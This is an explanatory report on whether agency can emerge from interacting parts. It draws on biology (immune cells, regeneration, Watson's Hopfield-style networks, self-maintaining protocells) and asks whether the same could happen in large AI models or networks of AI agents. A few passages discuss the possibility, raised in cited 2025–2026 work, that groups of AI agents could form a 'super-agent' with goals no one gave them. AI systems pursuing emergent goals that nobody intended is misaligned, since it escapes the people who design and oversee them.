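# Whether Agency Can Emerge from Many Interacting Autonomous Parts, and Whether This Applies to Large AI Systems

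## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Agency is the capacity to act so as to bring about some outcomes rather than others. People and animals have it. Many biologists would say that single cells have it too, but almost nobody would say that the molecules inside a cell do. Biologists and philosophers have long asked how a whole comes to have agency when its parts have little or none. The question has recently been extended to large AI systems because they also consist of many interacting parts.

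A film that David Rogers made through a microscope at Vanderbilt University in the 1950s illustrates the problem. A neutrophil, a human immune cell that engulfs microbes, crawls among red blood cells after a *Staphylococcus* bacterium. The bacterium zigzags, and the neutrophil turns after it and eventually catches and swallows it. Ball (2023), in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, finds it nearly impossible to watch this without seeing a predator and its prey.

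The same film can also be described without a goal. Stossel (1999), in *Neutrophil Chasing Bacteria*, attributed the movement to a chemical attractant. He was unsure which one, but suggested it might be short peptides from the bacterium or a fragment of a blood protein that forms when antibodies react to the bacterium. The cell does not respond to the red cells, and its front edge is stiff enough to push them aside. Yet Stossel, who first put "chasing" in quotation marks, wrote a few lines later that the neutrophil "relentlessly pursues the microbe".

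Describing the cell as pursuing the bacterium mainly helps us predict what the cell will do. Someone who knows nothing about the attractant, but assumes the cell is chasing the bacterium, can predict where the cell will head if the bacterium doubles back. Ball illustrates this with a cannonball and a pigeon dropping from the Tower of Pisa. Newton's laws are enough to predict the cannonball's path. The pigeon obeys the same laws, but to predict even roughly what it will do, we have to assume that it does not want to hit the ground.

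Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, add that goals make explanations shorter and suggest hypotheses. Saying that the heart is for pumping blood takes one line, while a full mechanical account would take a book. But they note that explaining something by its goal can also mislead about the underlying mechanism. Biologists once explained worker bees as servants of the queen, which obscured the more complicated fact that the workers collectively control her.

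### Agents, goals and autonomy

Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, reviewed the definitions in use and noted that broad ones can include thermostats, or even soap bubbles. A narrower definition, which Ball takes from the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, requires a system to have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, and have goals.

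It is better to start from the broad sense of "agent", which is a system that acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others. A household thermostat only just counts, because it switches the heating on and off to hold a room at one temperature. Including such a simple device is acceptable, because a definition that required a living body would rule out agency in AI systems before anyone had examined one.

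Goal-directedness means reaching the same outcome from different starting points and despite disturbances. Babcock and McShea's *Agency as Internal Control* takes two observable signs of it from the philosopher Ernest Nagel. Persistence is the tendency to return to a path after being knocked off it, and plasticity is the tendency to find that path from many starting points. A commuter who gets home from any part of town, even when the usual road is closed, shows both.

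Babcock and McShea use the example of the dung beetle, which rolls its ball of dung away from the pile in a straight line. It stays on course over stones, through grass and across an experimenter's hand, whichever side of the pile it starts from. When experimenters fitted beetles with small shields that hid the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile, because they steer by polarised light overhead.

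The problem is that a marble in a bowl also shows these two signs. It rolls back to the bottom after a nudge, and it gets there from anywhere on the side. Babcock and McShea accept such cases. They consider a rock falling down a well minimally goal-directed, but with little or no agency, because all the direction comes from gravity, outside the rock. Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, requires more of the behaviour itself. A goal-directed system must be able to go round an obstacle, moving away from its goal for a while in order to get closer later. A marble that comes to rest behind a ridge stays there. Watson's requirement is probably easier to apply to a machine, since an experimenter can put an obstacle in the way and watch, whereas deciding if the direction comes from inside or outside requires knowing how the machine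 works.

Autonomy is the degree to which a part or a system sets its own behaviour. Babcock and McShea picture two swimmers who both move steadily away from a beach. A rip current is carrying one of them out, while the other is getting away from some noisy children. From the air, their paths might look alike, but only the second swimmer is setting the course. A bacterium, which controls the flagellum that propels it, has more autonomy in this sense than a rock, which controls no part of itself. Ball and many other writers on biology use the word in a stronger sense, to mean that a system continuously produces and repairs the parts and conditions that keep it in existence. This report calls that self-maintenance.

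### Scale and emergence

A scale is a level of organisation. In football, the scales are the player, the team and the league. For living things, *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) lists molecules, cells, organs, organisms and ecosystems. The corresponding scales in AI are a unit in a neural network, the whole model, and a network of models.

Goals need not exist at every scale. To find which things are candidates for having them, Bourrat and Barron imagine removing a thing from its normal surroundings and putting it back somewhere in them at random. The thing is a candidate if it would survive and reproduce. Many cells and most organisms would, and so would some colonies, such as the hives that beekeepers routinely move. A gene would not, nor would a heart unless a surgeon reconnected it. Most tissues and organs fail the test although they are larger than cells, so a larger assembly is not automatically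 a better candidate than a smaller one.

Emergence, in its loosest sense, means that a whole has a property that no part has alone. *Varieties of Emergence* (Chalmers, 2002) points out that this is true of filing cabinets and decks of cards, so it cannot be what people find remarkable about life or minds. The serious disagreement is over whether one could work out the property of the whole from facts about the parts.

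Emergence is weak if one could, at least in principle, deduce the behaviour of the whole from facts about its parts. Bedau gives a more exact definition, in which a state of the whole is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules governing the parts and conditions outside the system, but only by simulating the system step by step. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of squares that are each alive or dead. At every step, a dead square comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive, and a live square survives only if two or three were. The rules don't mention movement, but one pattern of five live squares, the "glider", travels diagonally across the grid, one square every four steps. Another pattern of five squares grows so irregularly that Bedau knew of no way to find out whether it would grow forever except to run it. Chalmers defines weak emergence by how unexpected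 the result is, which depends partly on the observer. Bedau's definition doesn't depend on the observer, so it is more useful when the dispute is about what a system is really like.

Strong emergence is a much larger claim. A property of the whole is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in principle, from all the truths about the parts. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case. Bedau finds the idea "uncomfortably like magic" and sees no thriving science that uses it.

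The debate about agency mostly does not require higher-scale behavior to be irreducible to what happens below. Bourrat and Barron defend talk of goals at higher scales, though they hold that everything at those scales reduces in principle to lower ones. Watson's account is meant to apply even when a complete mechanical explanation is available. So a mechanical explanation of every step an AI system takes would not, by itself, show that the system is not an agent, just as a neutrophil's mechanisms do not by themselves rule out its agency.

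### Three claims that run together

People who argue about emergent agency in AI often conflate three claims that need separate support. The first is that agency in living things arises from semi-independent parts at several scales. The second is that the same kind of organization also produces agency in things that are not alive. The third is that AI systems that exist now, or soon will, are organized this way.

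Watson asks whether a biological whole has more agency than its parts, for example whether an animal solves problems that its cells could not solve if they were organised differently. He does not try to sort agents from mere mechanisms, and one can answer his question without first deciding whether a cell is "really" an agent.

Ball makes the usual argument for extending agency from biology to other materials. Cells are agents and their molecules are not, and he calls this "a kind of existence proof" that artificial objects, in large and complex enough aggregates, might develop agency too. This is a good argument against the view that non-agents can never add up to an agent. It is weaker as an argument about computers, because it leaves open which features of the molecules make the cell an agent. *Interrogating artificial agency* describes a family of theories on which an organism's goals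 are its own because they help to keep it alive. Someone who holds such a theory can accept everything Watson writes about cells and still deny that the result applies to software, which has no metabolism to maintain.

One can also leave the question about materials open and still deny that today's machines have agency. Gardner and Baulin do roughly this. They reserve "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which so far arguably include only organisms, and they call current AI systems "agentic", meaning that they give the impression of agency. Ball likewise wrote in 2023 that there was not yet a persuasive case for agency in any artificial system, but he was judging the machines of the time, and machines have changed a great deal since. Gardner and Baulin's verdict should last longer because it rests on a definition, so overturning it would take a self-producing model,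 not just a more capable one.

### AI agents, and where a larger one might arise

An AI agent is built on a general-purpose AI model, usually a large language model, which is a neural network that has learned to continue text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers connect the model to tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface, and call the tools and connecting code "scaffolding". A user states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent plans and acts towards it with much less human help than a chatbot needs.

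A multi-agent system is several AI agents that interact, whether or not they were designed to. Sometimes a developer gives each agent a role. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, treats groups without assigned roles separately because those are where to look for emergent behaviour. It also urges caution with words borrowed from human settings, such as "self-organization". Large groups are likely to be common. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that software is easy to copy, so a developer can spread the cost of training one model over millions of running copies.

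In the broad sense, these systems are already agents, with goals that their users gave them. The open question is whether something larger can form, with an emergent goal. An emergent goal is one that a group pursues although nobody gave it to any member and no designer intended it. A collective agent is a group that is itself an agent, whatever its members are.

Such a larger agent might arise in two places. One is inside a single model, among the units of its neural network, each of which does little more than add up weighted inputs and pass on a number. Watson gives a small example, a network that must output yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. No single unit of this kind can do this, because each can only draw one straight line between yes and no, and the task needs two. Two units feeding a third can do it, and Watson shows two such networks that get all four training cases right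 but disagree on half of all possible inputs. What either of the first two units contributes depends on what the other is doing. This dependence is a real but modest property of the whole network, and nothing in it yet looks like a goal.

Agency might also emerge among many interacting models. Hammond and colleagues use the termite mound as their example. One termite cannot build a mound, and it would be strange to say that it is trying to, but the goal of building one predicts the colony's behavior very well. When they wrote, in early 2025, they knew of no collective agency among advanced AI agents and called discussion of it speculative. The worry has since become more common. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) raises the possibility that simple AI systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" with goals that none of them has. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*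 (2026) defines emergent collective agency as new capabilities or goals that no single agent possesses. A group can meet this definition by gaining new capabilities without having any new goal.

The parts also differ greatly in autonomy. A unit in a network does what its weights and inputs determine, while an AI agent chooses its next step from a wide range of options. If agency in living things depends on semi-independent parts, then a large group of AI agents resembles the cells in a body more closely than the units inside a single model do.

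Biologists such as Michael Levin see agents at many scales of the body and hold that living things build agency from semi-independent parts. Others answer that only self-maintaining systems have goals of their own. Some philosophers of social groups think that a group must have its own way of forming judgments to be an agent, and that these judgments can differ from what its members believe. A more permissive view is that a group is an agent whenever treating it as one lets us predict its behaviour. Some AI researchers argue that networks of AI systems could acquire goals nobody gave them.

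This disagreement is partly about how to use the word "agent", which no experiment will settle. It is also about three questions of fact: whether the whole carries information that its parts lack, whether groups of AI agents organise themselves when nobody tells them to, and whether a group's goal is ever more than the goal its members already share.

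## The view that living things build agency from semi-independent parts

A newt's kidney tubule is a tiny pipe whose cross-section is normally a ring of eight to ten cells. In the 1940s, the embryologist Gerhard Fankhauser studied amphibians with extra chromosomes, which make the cells larger. Their kidney tubules still had the usual shape. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, explain that fewer of the large cells form the ring, and if the cells are enormous, a single cell bends around on itself and leaves a channel in the middle.

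The cells normally build the pipe by signalling to one another, but the giant cell builds it by bending its internal skeleton. A marble, by contrast, has only one way to get to the bottom of a bowl. *Mind Everywhere* (2026) gives the pipe as an example of having several ways to reach the same goal, which it counts among the signs of goal-directedness.

Cells are semi-independent. A cell feeds itself, senses its surroundings and acts on them, but its neighbours influence what it does. Michael Levin and others think a larger agent forms when such parts exchange information in the right way.

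### How cells make a body that corrects itself

The account starts with parts that can already solve small problems. A bacterium searching for food swims straight for a while, then tumbles to face a random direction. It compares the nutrient concentration now with that of a moment ago, and tumbles again if the concentration has not risen. Ball points out that this requires a memory, though a very short one. Cells in an animal's body have comparable abilities, so the body does not have to manage every detail of what they do.

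The cells also need coupling, which means each cell's behaviour depends on the states of others. Cells release chemicals that their neighbours detect, and they share electrical signals. Pezzulo and Levin think sharing electrical signals lets a group of cells hold a much larger "set point" than any one of them could. A set point is the value a control system works to restore, such as the temperature set on a thermostat. A single cell's set points concern its own chemistry, while a group's can be the shape of an organ.

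Signals then have to pass between scales. In an embryo, cells secrete molecules in bulk, which spread into gradients called morphogenetic fields that cover far more tissue than any one cell. These gradients in turn change what each cell does, including where it moves and which genes it switches on. Babcock and McShea describe how a cell that strays by chance receives signals that nudge it back. Levin's *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) proposes more generally that a larger system steers its parts by limiting their options and rewarding broad outcomes, while leaving the details to them.

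The body can therefore correct errors that none of its cells detects. When a salamander loses part of a leg, it regrows the right amount. According to *Mind Everywhere*, this depends on information about how much is gone and how much remains. A cell at the stump may be healthy even though the leg as a whole is too short.

These observations are solid, but it is less clear that they show the pursuit of a goal. A developing cell's pattern of gene activity tends to settle into one of a few stable states, much as a marble rolls into one of several valleys. Ball doubts that there is a clear line between settling like this and having a goal. Planarian flatworms are harder to explain as simply settling. Barium, which blocks the channels that carry potassium through cell membranes, rapidly destroys a planarian's head, but the worm then grows a new one that works despite the barium. Pezzulo and Levin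 report that the new head differs in the activity of only a handful of genes out of tens of thousands. The worms had not met this problem in their evolutionary history, so the new head is not simply a return to the old state. Still, a general stress response that evolved for other purposes might explain how the worms adapt.

If this account is right, we should expect something like cancer when the coupling between cells fails. Ball lists what normally keeps cells in line, including genes that suppress tumours, controls on when a cell may divide, and the tendency of damaged cells to kill themselves. When these fail, the cells go on feeding, dividing and responding to their surroundings at the body's expense. Pezzulo and Levin therefore interpret cancer as a change in the scale at which goals are coordinated, in which cells keep their local goals but the body no longer coordinates them. Most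 machines don't break down this way, since a part that comes loose, such as a car's gearbox, does not keep operating on its own.

This interpretation is compatible with the genetic explanation of cancer, because a mutation may well break the coupling. It supports the claim that a body's unity depends on constant coordination among parts with their own goals. But as Ball notes, listing the controls that keep cells working for the body does not explain how the body came to have a goal.

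### How a whole can do better than its parts

Watson tries to explain this without assuming that the whole started with a goal. He starts from parts whose preferences conflict. Suppose three friends must each wear a red or a blue shirt, and each wants a different colour from the other two. They can't all succeed, because at least two must match. Physicists call this frustration. A large system with many such conflicts has many arrangements in which no part can improve matters by changing alone, and some of these are much better than others. If every part takes any immediate improvement available, the system often gets stuck in a mediocre arrangement.

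One can write this down for a network of units that are each on or off, of a kind that the physicist John Hopfield made famous. Let s_i be +1 if unit i is on and −1 if it is off. Let w_ij be positive if units i and j are better off matching, and negative if they are better off differing. The total frustration is then

E = −Σ w_ij s_i s_j

where the sum runs over all pairs of units. Each unit switches whenever that lowers E, and the network stops when no single switch would.

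To do better, the network has to let E rise for a while. Watson requires any goal-directed system to be able to go around an obstacle in this way, which he also calls delayed gratification. Random jolts would sometimes push the network out of a poor arrangement, but he doesn't count them as this ability because they carry no information about the problem. A rolling ball's momentum carries a little information, since the ball can coast over a small bump in the direction it has been going. The ball loses that information as soon as it changes direction, so Watson considers it close to having no agency.

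The network can acquire much better information through a simple procedure. It settles into an arrangement, the states of its units are scrambled while the links between them are kept, and it settles again, many times over. Each time it settles, every link changes slightly in proportion to s_i s_j. This shifts each pair of units towards matching if their states match and towards differing if they differ. The process is called Hebbian learning, after the psychologist Donald Hebb. The network improves without any signal about which arrangements are good because, when the conflicts are between pairs of units, it can usually reach good arrangements from more starting points than bad ones. It therefore settles into good arrangements more often and reinforces them more. The changed links can also lead it to good arrangements that it has never visited.

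Changing the links also changes the problem and could make it easier, so Watson measures the experienced network's E with the original links. The network reaches good arrangements more often than before, and E sometimes rises a long way before the network gets there.

He thinks the same can happen without neurons. He helped build a model of a social network whose members each pursue their own interests but can pay more attention to some relationships than to others. Under some conditions, their total welfare falls for a while and then ends up higher than it could otherwise have been. A model of an ecosystem behaves similarly, although selection in it acts only on individuals, not on whole ecosystems. If these models are a good guide to nature, a whole can become more capable than its parts without a designer or competition with other wholes.

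Watson judges whether the experienced network behaves better, and not just differently, by the goals of its parts. An arrangement is better if it satisfies more of those goals, whatever they are. This is his answer to the objection that "better" is only the observer's opinion, though he accepts that the result depends on which parts and goals one starts with. Bodies are an awkward case for this standard, because many cells die for the body's sake and few leave descendants beyond it. But the cells do very well as a group, since single-celled organisms do not normally form colonies of tens of trillions that survive for decades on dry land.

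Watson's measure also limits how much his account can explain about AI. In his models, the whole gets the parts more of what they already wanted. This could explain how a group becomes much better at pursuing its members' goals, but it does less to explain how a new goal could emerge. The closest thing to an emergent goal in the models is the members' total welfare, which no member aims at but which is only the sum of what each member wants.

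### A model in which groups suddenly respond as one

Hebbian learning changes how strongly each unit influences what the others do. *An ability to respond begins with inner alignment*, by Tissot, Levin, Watson and colleagues, studies a computational model in which the relations between units affect when they act.

Each unit in the model can take one of two actions, and it takes the one that reduces its stress. A unit is under stress, or frustrated, when its state conflicts with what other units or outside conditions require of it. The model adds positive feedback on the timing of the units' responses, so units that happen to respond at about the same time respond more and more in sync. Tissot and colleagues compare this loosely to the way weakly coupled oscillators synchronise, such as two pendulum clocks on the same wall.

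A made-up example with four units, each either on or off, shows why timing could matter so much. A match between A and B is worth 3 points to each, and so is a match between C and D. A match between units from different pairs is worth 1 point to each. Suppose A and B are on while C and D are off. If A switches off alone, it gains 2 points by matching C and D but loses 3 by no longer matching B, so it stays on. The other three units are in the same position, so all four are stuck, although each would score higher if they all matched. If A and B switch off at the same moment, however, they keep their 3-point match and gain all four 1-point matches. Switching together lets the pair respond to weak outside pressures that neither unit would respond to alone.

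In the model, groups of synchronized units "quite suddenly" become able to respond to outside stress in the same minimal way as a single unit. Watson describes this as a change in the problem the system is solving. The system now searches through the settings of groups rather than single units, so it can jump to a better arrangement without passing through the worse ones in between.

Tissot and colleagues report a measurable increase in problem-solving ability. Watson calls the mechanism "significantly superior" to the other models in some cases, but gives no figure. The four-unit example suggests that these are problems containing clusters of units with strong ties to each other and weak ties to units outside the cluster. Acting in step should help with such problems, but it would probably do harm if the wrong units fell into step.

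The units in the model already act to reduce their stress, so they have a very simple kind of agency from the start. The model shows how this agency can extend from units to groups, but not how agency could come from parts that have none. It also doesn't explain how new kinds of goals could arise, because the groups have the same kind of goal as the units.

Real animals can also respond collectively once a disturbance is strong enough. *The emergence of a collective sensory response threshold in ant colonies* (2022) describes experiments in which researchers raised the temperature for colonies of 36 tagged ants and counted how many were active outside the nest. Small rises seldom set off a response by the colony, and large ones nearly always did. The ants' responses were strongly correlated, so the researchers inferred that interactions between ants create positive feedback. This supports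 the idea that feedback among semi-independent animals can produce a group decision. The experiments didn't test whether feedback on timing alone would be enough, or whether the colony solves problems that its ants could not.

### Levin's nested competence and the proposal to build AI this way

Levin compares agents of all kinds by the size, in space and time, of the largest goal each can pursue. He calls this the agent's cognitive light cone, borrowing a term from physics for the region that a flash of light can reach. In Pezzulo and Levin's examples, a bacterium's light cone covers the local concentration of sugar. A group of amphibian cells can aim to build a limb and to rebuild it after damage. A person can work to stabilise world food prices over the coming century, which is longer than the person will live.

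Competence is nested if each scale relies on the problem-solving abilities of the scale below. Pezzulo and Levin describe tadpoles with an eye that experimenters had placed on the tail. The eye's nerve connected to the spinal cord and not to the brain, yet the tadpoles could learn from what they saw with it, even though they had not evolved with this arrangement. Presumably the parts were flexible enough for the eye to develop normally in the wrong place, its nerve to form a different connection, and the brain to use signals that arrived by an unusual route.

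Nested parts do not always form a larger agent. Pezzulo and Levin accept that light cones can shrink or break up, and that collectives can produce conflict and rigidity as well as competence. A body must constantly keep its parts from pursuing goals of their own. Some biologists also doubt that self-organisation alone can do this. Ball cites Arnellos and Moreno, who think that complex animal behaviour, especially movement, needs a nervous system to coordinate the whole.

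Pezzulo and Levin propose building AI on five principles from biology. Parts at every scale should have some autonomy. A system should grow through the self-assembly of active components, rebuild itself continually, and take advantage of physical constraints. Signals should run throughout the system, so that the parts can organise themselves while the goals of the whole guide them from above. They think today's AI largely lacks the flexibility these principles give living things, because people choose its architecture and training data, whereas organisms set their own goals from the start. They mention one modest exception, some multi-agent versions of ordinary sorting algorithms, which can work around defects without instructions for handling them.

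This is a research plan, not a report on a working system. Levin's laboratory also receives funding from Astonishing Labs, a company that hopes to work on biologically inspired AI. But the plan fits well with Watson's models, and together they suggest which groups of AI agents deserve attention. If a developer fixes which agents communicate and what they pass on, the relations between them cannot change with experience, so the kind of learning Watson describes cannot happen. Agents that choose which others to consult and record the results can change their relations, so a group of them seems more likely to form a whole that is more capable than its parts.

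### How much the existence proof proves

Ball's existence proof relies on cells being agents although their molecules are not. He thinks a gene is too simple internally to be an agent, that proteins and whole genomes are at best weak candidates, and that agency begins "in earnest" with the whole cell. Levin cannot use this argument as it stands, because he and Pezzulo hold that even molecules have a primitive kind of competence and that networks of molecules can learn. If that amounts to agency, then cells are not a case of agency arising from parts that have none.

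Even if Ball is right about both cells and molecules, his argument shows only that agency can emerge from interacting parts, not that we should expect it to. Rocks, puddles and clouds also consist of molecules, as does almost everything else that is not an agent. Cells are exceptional because they are the product of billions of years of natural selection, in which some arrangements survived and the rest died out.

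The history of multicellular life gives a rough idea of how likely semi-independent parts are to form a larger agent. Ball notes that multicellular organisms evolved several times, but complex ones evolved only three times, as animals, plants and fungi. That is rare, given how many single-celled organisms have lived and for how long. But experimenters have produced multicellular organisms from single-celled ones in the laboratory by applying suitable selection. So the step to multicellularity may be fairly easy when selection favours it, and rare otherwise.

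Some researchers think that physics can produce part of the organisation of living things without selection. Perunov and colleagues, whose theory Ball describes, argue that complex systems with a steady supply of energy tend to adapt to fluctuations in their surroundings, even if they do not reproduce. Egbert and colleagues propose that chemical systems that are not yet alive could regulate their surroundings in ways that help them last. Ball considers it unsettled how much of the organisation of living things came from physics like this and how much required selection.

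Xenobots are perhaps the most useful comparison for AI. Experimenters make these small living structures by freeing frog cells from the usual constraints of the embryo. Watson mentions clusters of skin cells that swim freely. Natural selection had acted on the cells, but never on such clusters. AI agents in a newly formed group may be in a similar position, because training has made each agent competent without necessarily rewarding anything the group does. But the agents are probably less suited to working together than the frog cells, which descend from cells that had been cooperating in bodies for hundreds of millions of years.

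### Whether the parts do all the causal work

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim challenged the idea that emergent properties can cause things. He argued that the physical state underlying an emergent property is already enough to cause whatever the property seems to cause. For example, if molecules determine everything a body does, it is hard to see what is left for the body to cause.

Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, argue that an organism as a whole can cause things. They separate Kim's challenge from the simpler suggestion that a component, such as a brain circuit, is the real cause of what the organism does. They answer the simpler suggestion by arguing that components seldom work alone. For example, biologists have identified a pathway in bacteria from a food receptor to the flagellum. But the same stimulus can have different effects depending on the cell's metabolic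 state, and the pathway looks self-contained only in experiments that hold this state constant.

They answer Kim mainly by considering what would have happened if the details had been different. A neuron typically fires if enough signals reach it within a short time, and the exact timing of each signal usually doesn't matter. If a neuron fires in response to one pattern of signals, it would also have fired in response to a slightly different pattern that was still strong enough, but not to one that was too weak. So the firing depended on whether the signals reached the threshold, not on the molecular details of how they did so. Philosophers call a higher-scale state "multiply realisable" when many different lower-scale states would produce it.

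Potter and Mitchell also argue that quantum physics leaves room for causes at higher scales, because the lowest-scale state of a system fixes only the probabilities of what happens next. This is the weakest part of their case, because rocks are subject to quantum indeterminacy too, and a random event is no more up to the organism than a determined one. The argument about thresholds would work just as well in a deterministic world.

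Their point about history is better. The molecules inside a bacterium explain how it swims towards food, but to explain why it has those molecules, one has to mention that its ancestors survived by swimming towards food. Watson separates "how" from "why" in the same way, using his small network that must output yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Either of the two middle units can compute any of eight different functions, and the network can still get every training case right. After training, it is easy to describe what each unit does, but it does that rather than something else because of what the other unit does.

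A follower of Kim can accept all this and still insist that "threshold" is just a convenient name for many molecular states, which do all the causing. Levin grants that anyone who examines a decision in enough detail will see "just physics". The metaphysical question probably remains open, but the answer matters less for AI than one might expect, because Kim's challenge applies equally to people. If people are agents even though their molecules cause everything they do, then a group of AI agents could also be an agent even though its members cause everything it does.

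### A rival account in which direction comes from above

Babcock and McShea look at the same embryos and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their "field theory", a goal-directed thing is always inside a larger structure, called a field, that directs it. For a dung beetle keeping to a straight line, the field is the polarised light overhead. The beetle needs its brain to detect the light and move its legs, but nothing in its brain can supply new information about which way to go. A beetle that relied on a built-in map or a fixed sequence of steps would be lost as soon as something knocked it off course.

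Babcock and McShea take the morphogenetic field to be the source of direction in an embryo. They argue that genes are essential to the cell's machinery but are too deep inside the cell to contain any information about where the cell should go or what the organism needs. They conclude that this information must exist at a larger scale.

On this view, whether something is an agent depends on where the fields that direct it are. A swimmer escaping noisy children is an agent because the wish for quiet is itself a field in the brain, which directs the smaller centres that control the muscles. The more such fields something contains, and the more deeply they are nested, the more agency it has. Something with no such fields inside it can still be directed, but it is not an agent. On the Aldabra atoll, for example, birds called rails have evolved flightlessness more than once. The lineage persistently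 evolves toward the same result, but the island's ecology directs it from outside.

Levin and Watson could reply that the cells make the morphogenetic field. Babcock and McShea agree that cells manufacture its molecules, but they deny that manufacturing a field is the same as guiding anything. The two sides therefore largely agree about what happens in an embryo, but disagree about whether the parts or the field direct it. Watson's networks are harder for field theory to explain, because nothing surrounds the units and the useful information lies in the links between them, which the units' own activity has shaped. Babcock and McShea define fields as spatial and as external to whatever they direct, so the whole set of links does not fit their definition. If the definition were broadened to include any pattern of connections, their theory would hardly conflict with Levin and Watson's view.

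For groups of AI agents, field theory suggests looking for the source of direction in whatever surrounds the agents, such as a common instruction, a scoring rule or a shared message board. Researchers could test this as others tested the dung beetles, by removing the shared structure and watching whether the agents lose direction. Agents that depended on a scoring rule set by someone else would resemble the rails of Aldabra, and could all head for the same result without forming a collective agent. If the agents had instead built the shared structure themselves and it existed only within the group, the field would be internal, and Babcock and McShea would have reason to credit the group with some agency of its own.

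## The view that only self-maintaining systems have goals of their own

Some biologists and philosophers hold that a goal belongs to a system only if the system's existence depends on reaching it. On this view, finding food is a bacterium's own goal, and not just a biologist's way of describing its movements, because the bacterium dies without food. A group of AI agents could build a shared message board, guide its actions by what its members wrote there, and still lose nothing if it failed at its task. Those who hold this view would therefore deny that the group had goals of its own.

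Ball's existence proof does not refute these critics' view, because cells maintain themselves. Anyone extending the proof to software has to show either that software could maintain itself or that it could have goals of its own without doing so.

### A cell that makes its own boundary

Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, explains self-maintenance with a protocell, a simple precursor of the first living cells. Three reactions run inside it:

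A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

F is food from outside and W is waste. Each trip round the loop uses up one A and makes two, so the loop can continue as long as food arrives. The loop also makes M, a molecule that joins with others of its kind to form a membrane around the reactions. The membrane keeps A, B and C from drifting apart, which would stop the reactions, and the reactions replace the membrane's molecules as they decay.

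These reactions have a right speed, although nobody sets it. If the loop makes M too slowly, the membrane falls apart. If the membrane lets food in too slowly, the loop runs down, and if it lets food in too fast, the cell bursts. The cell's own organisation therefore creates a norm, meaning a standard the cell can meet or fail to meet.

That norm gives the cell a goal, and the membrane gives it a boundary. To be an agent, the cell must also act, and movement that comes from within is not always action. A seizure, for example, serves no goal. Barandiaran thinks that the protocell begins to act when its membrane regulates what goes in and out, and that it acts more recognisably if it can swim towards food.

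A tornado also helps to sustain itself, because the whirl as a whole keeps the air moving in the pattern that makes it up. But it can do nothing to keep itself from disappearing when the weather changes.

A thermostat does even less for itself. It holds a room at 20°C or 5°C equally well, and is no worse off if the heating breaks down. The householder chose the temperature, and the manufacturer chose what the device senses and switches. A chess program is much the same. Its existence can depend on winning, since its developer may delete it if it keeps losing, but it is the developer who keeps it in existence.

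### Why Jaeger, Soto and Sonnenschein exclude machines

*Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (Soto and Sonnenschein, 2025) quotes the philosopher Álvaro Moreno's view that a system is autonomous "if it actively maintains its identity". Moreno thinks an agent must also change its conditions to its own benefit, for example by moving somewhere better. On this view, a cell that only repaired its membrane would maintain itself, and so be autonomous, but would not be an agent.

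*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) extends Moreno's work to language models. A cell makes its own proteins, maintains the conditions in which they fold correctly, and controls what crosses its membrane, and "nobody told it to do so". Jaeger argues that organisms can set their own goals because they can manufacture themselves. An algorithm gets its instructions, its data and its computing environment from someone else. He grants that it can have a purpose, contain a model of part of the world, and choose among tasks without direct human intervention, but says it does all this on somebody's behalf. He thinks training on huge datasets only makes it harder to see where the goal came from.

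Jaeger also predicted that algorithms would remain unable to handle ambiguous problems and would never surpass people in general intelligence. Progress since 2023 has made these predictions look poor. But his argument about goals doesn't depend on them, because a system could be better than any person at its work and still be pursuing someone else's goals.

The biologists Soto and Sonnenschein conclude that a machine's apparent agency reflects the agency of the people who made it. Their best reason is that an AI system could not maintain or reproduce itself or make its own hardware. They also argue that software is independent of its hardware, whereas an organism's functions are inseparable from its materials. This is true of the organisms we know, but it doesn't show that agency requires those materials. They also say that organisms always come from earlier organisms, but the first cells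 did not, and presumably they were agents too.

They also say that any harm from AI would be "totally attributable" to human beings. Who is to blame for harm is a separate question from whether machines are agents. A dog is an agent, but its owner may still be to blame when it bites someone.

### The argument applied to networks of AI

For a large network of AI agents, the argument is roughly this:

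1. A system has goals of its own only if it maintains itself.
2. No current AI model or AI agent maintains itself, because people supply its hardware, electricity, training and objectives.
3. Adding more of these components, or more communication between them, does not produce self-maintenance.
4. So a network of AI agents has no goals of its own, however large it is and however much information its members exchange.

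Soto and Sonnenschein give an example that supports the step from single systems to networks. They don't think an ecosystem is an agent, even though it is extremely complex and full of agents.

A thousand thermostats wired together still don't make or mend thermostats. But no molecule in Barandiaran's protocell maintains itself either. Self-maintenance appears when the molecules form a loop in which each helps to produce the others. Defenders of the argument therefore can't say that parts without self-maintenance never form a whole that has it, because on their own account life began this way.

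They can still say that a network doesn't acquire goals merely by growing or by communicating more. Its members would have to produce and repair one another, along with whatever they run on. Finding out whether they do requires examining how the network works, because its size is very little evidence either way.

### What goals are, or only where they first arose

The first things on Earth to have goals probably maintained themselves, but that leaves open whether later things with goals must do the same. The first lenses grew in the eyes of animals, but a glass lens also forms an image. The argument works only if self-maintenance is part of what it is to have a goal.

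The best reason to hold this view is that it explains how success and failure can matter to the system itself. Starving makes a bacterium worse off whether or not anyone is watching, whereas a rolling stone is no worse off if it gets stuck halfway down a hill, even though an observer could describe it as aiming for the bottom.

Living things have many goals that do nothing to keep them alive, which is a difficulty for this view. A honeybee that stings a mammal to defend the hive usually dies. Jaeger explains most such sacrifices by the benefit to the animal's relatives, and he regards human suicide as a rare exception that takes considerable effort. Neither point shows how such a goal helps the individual survive.

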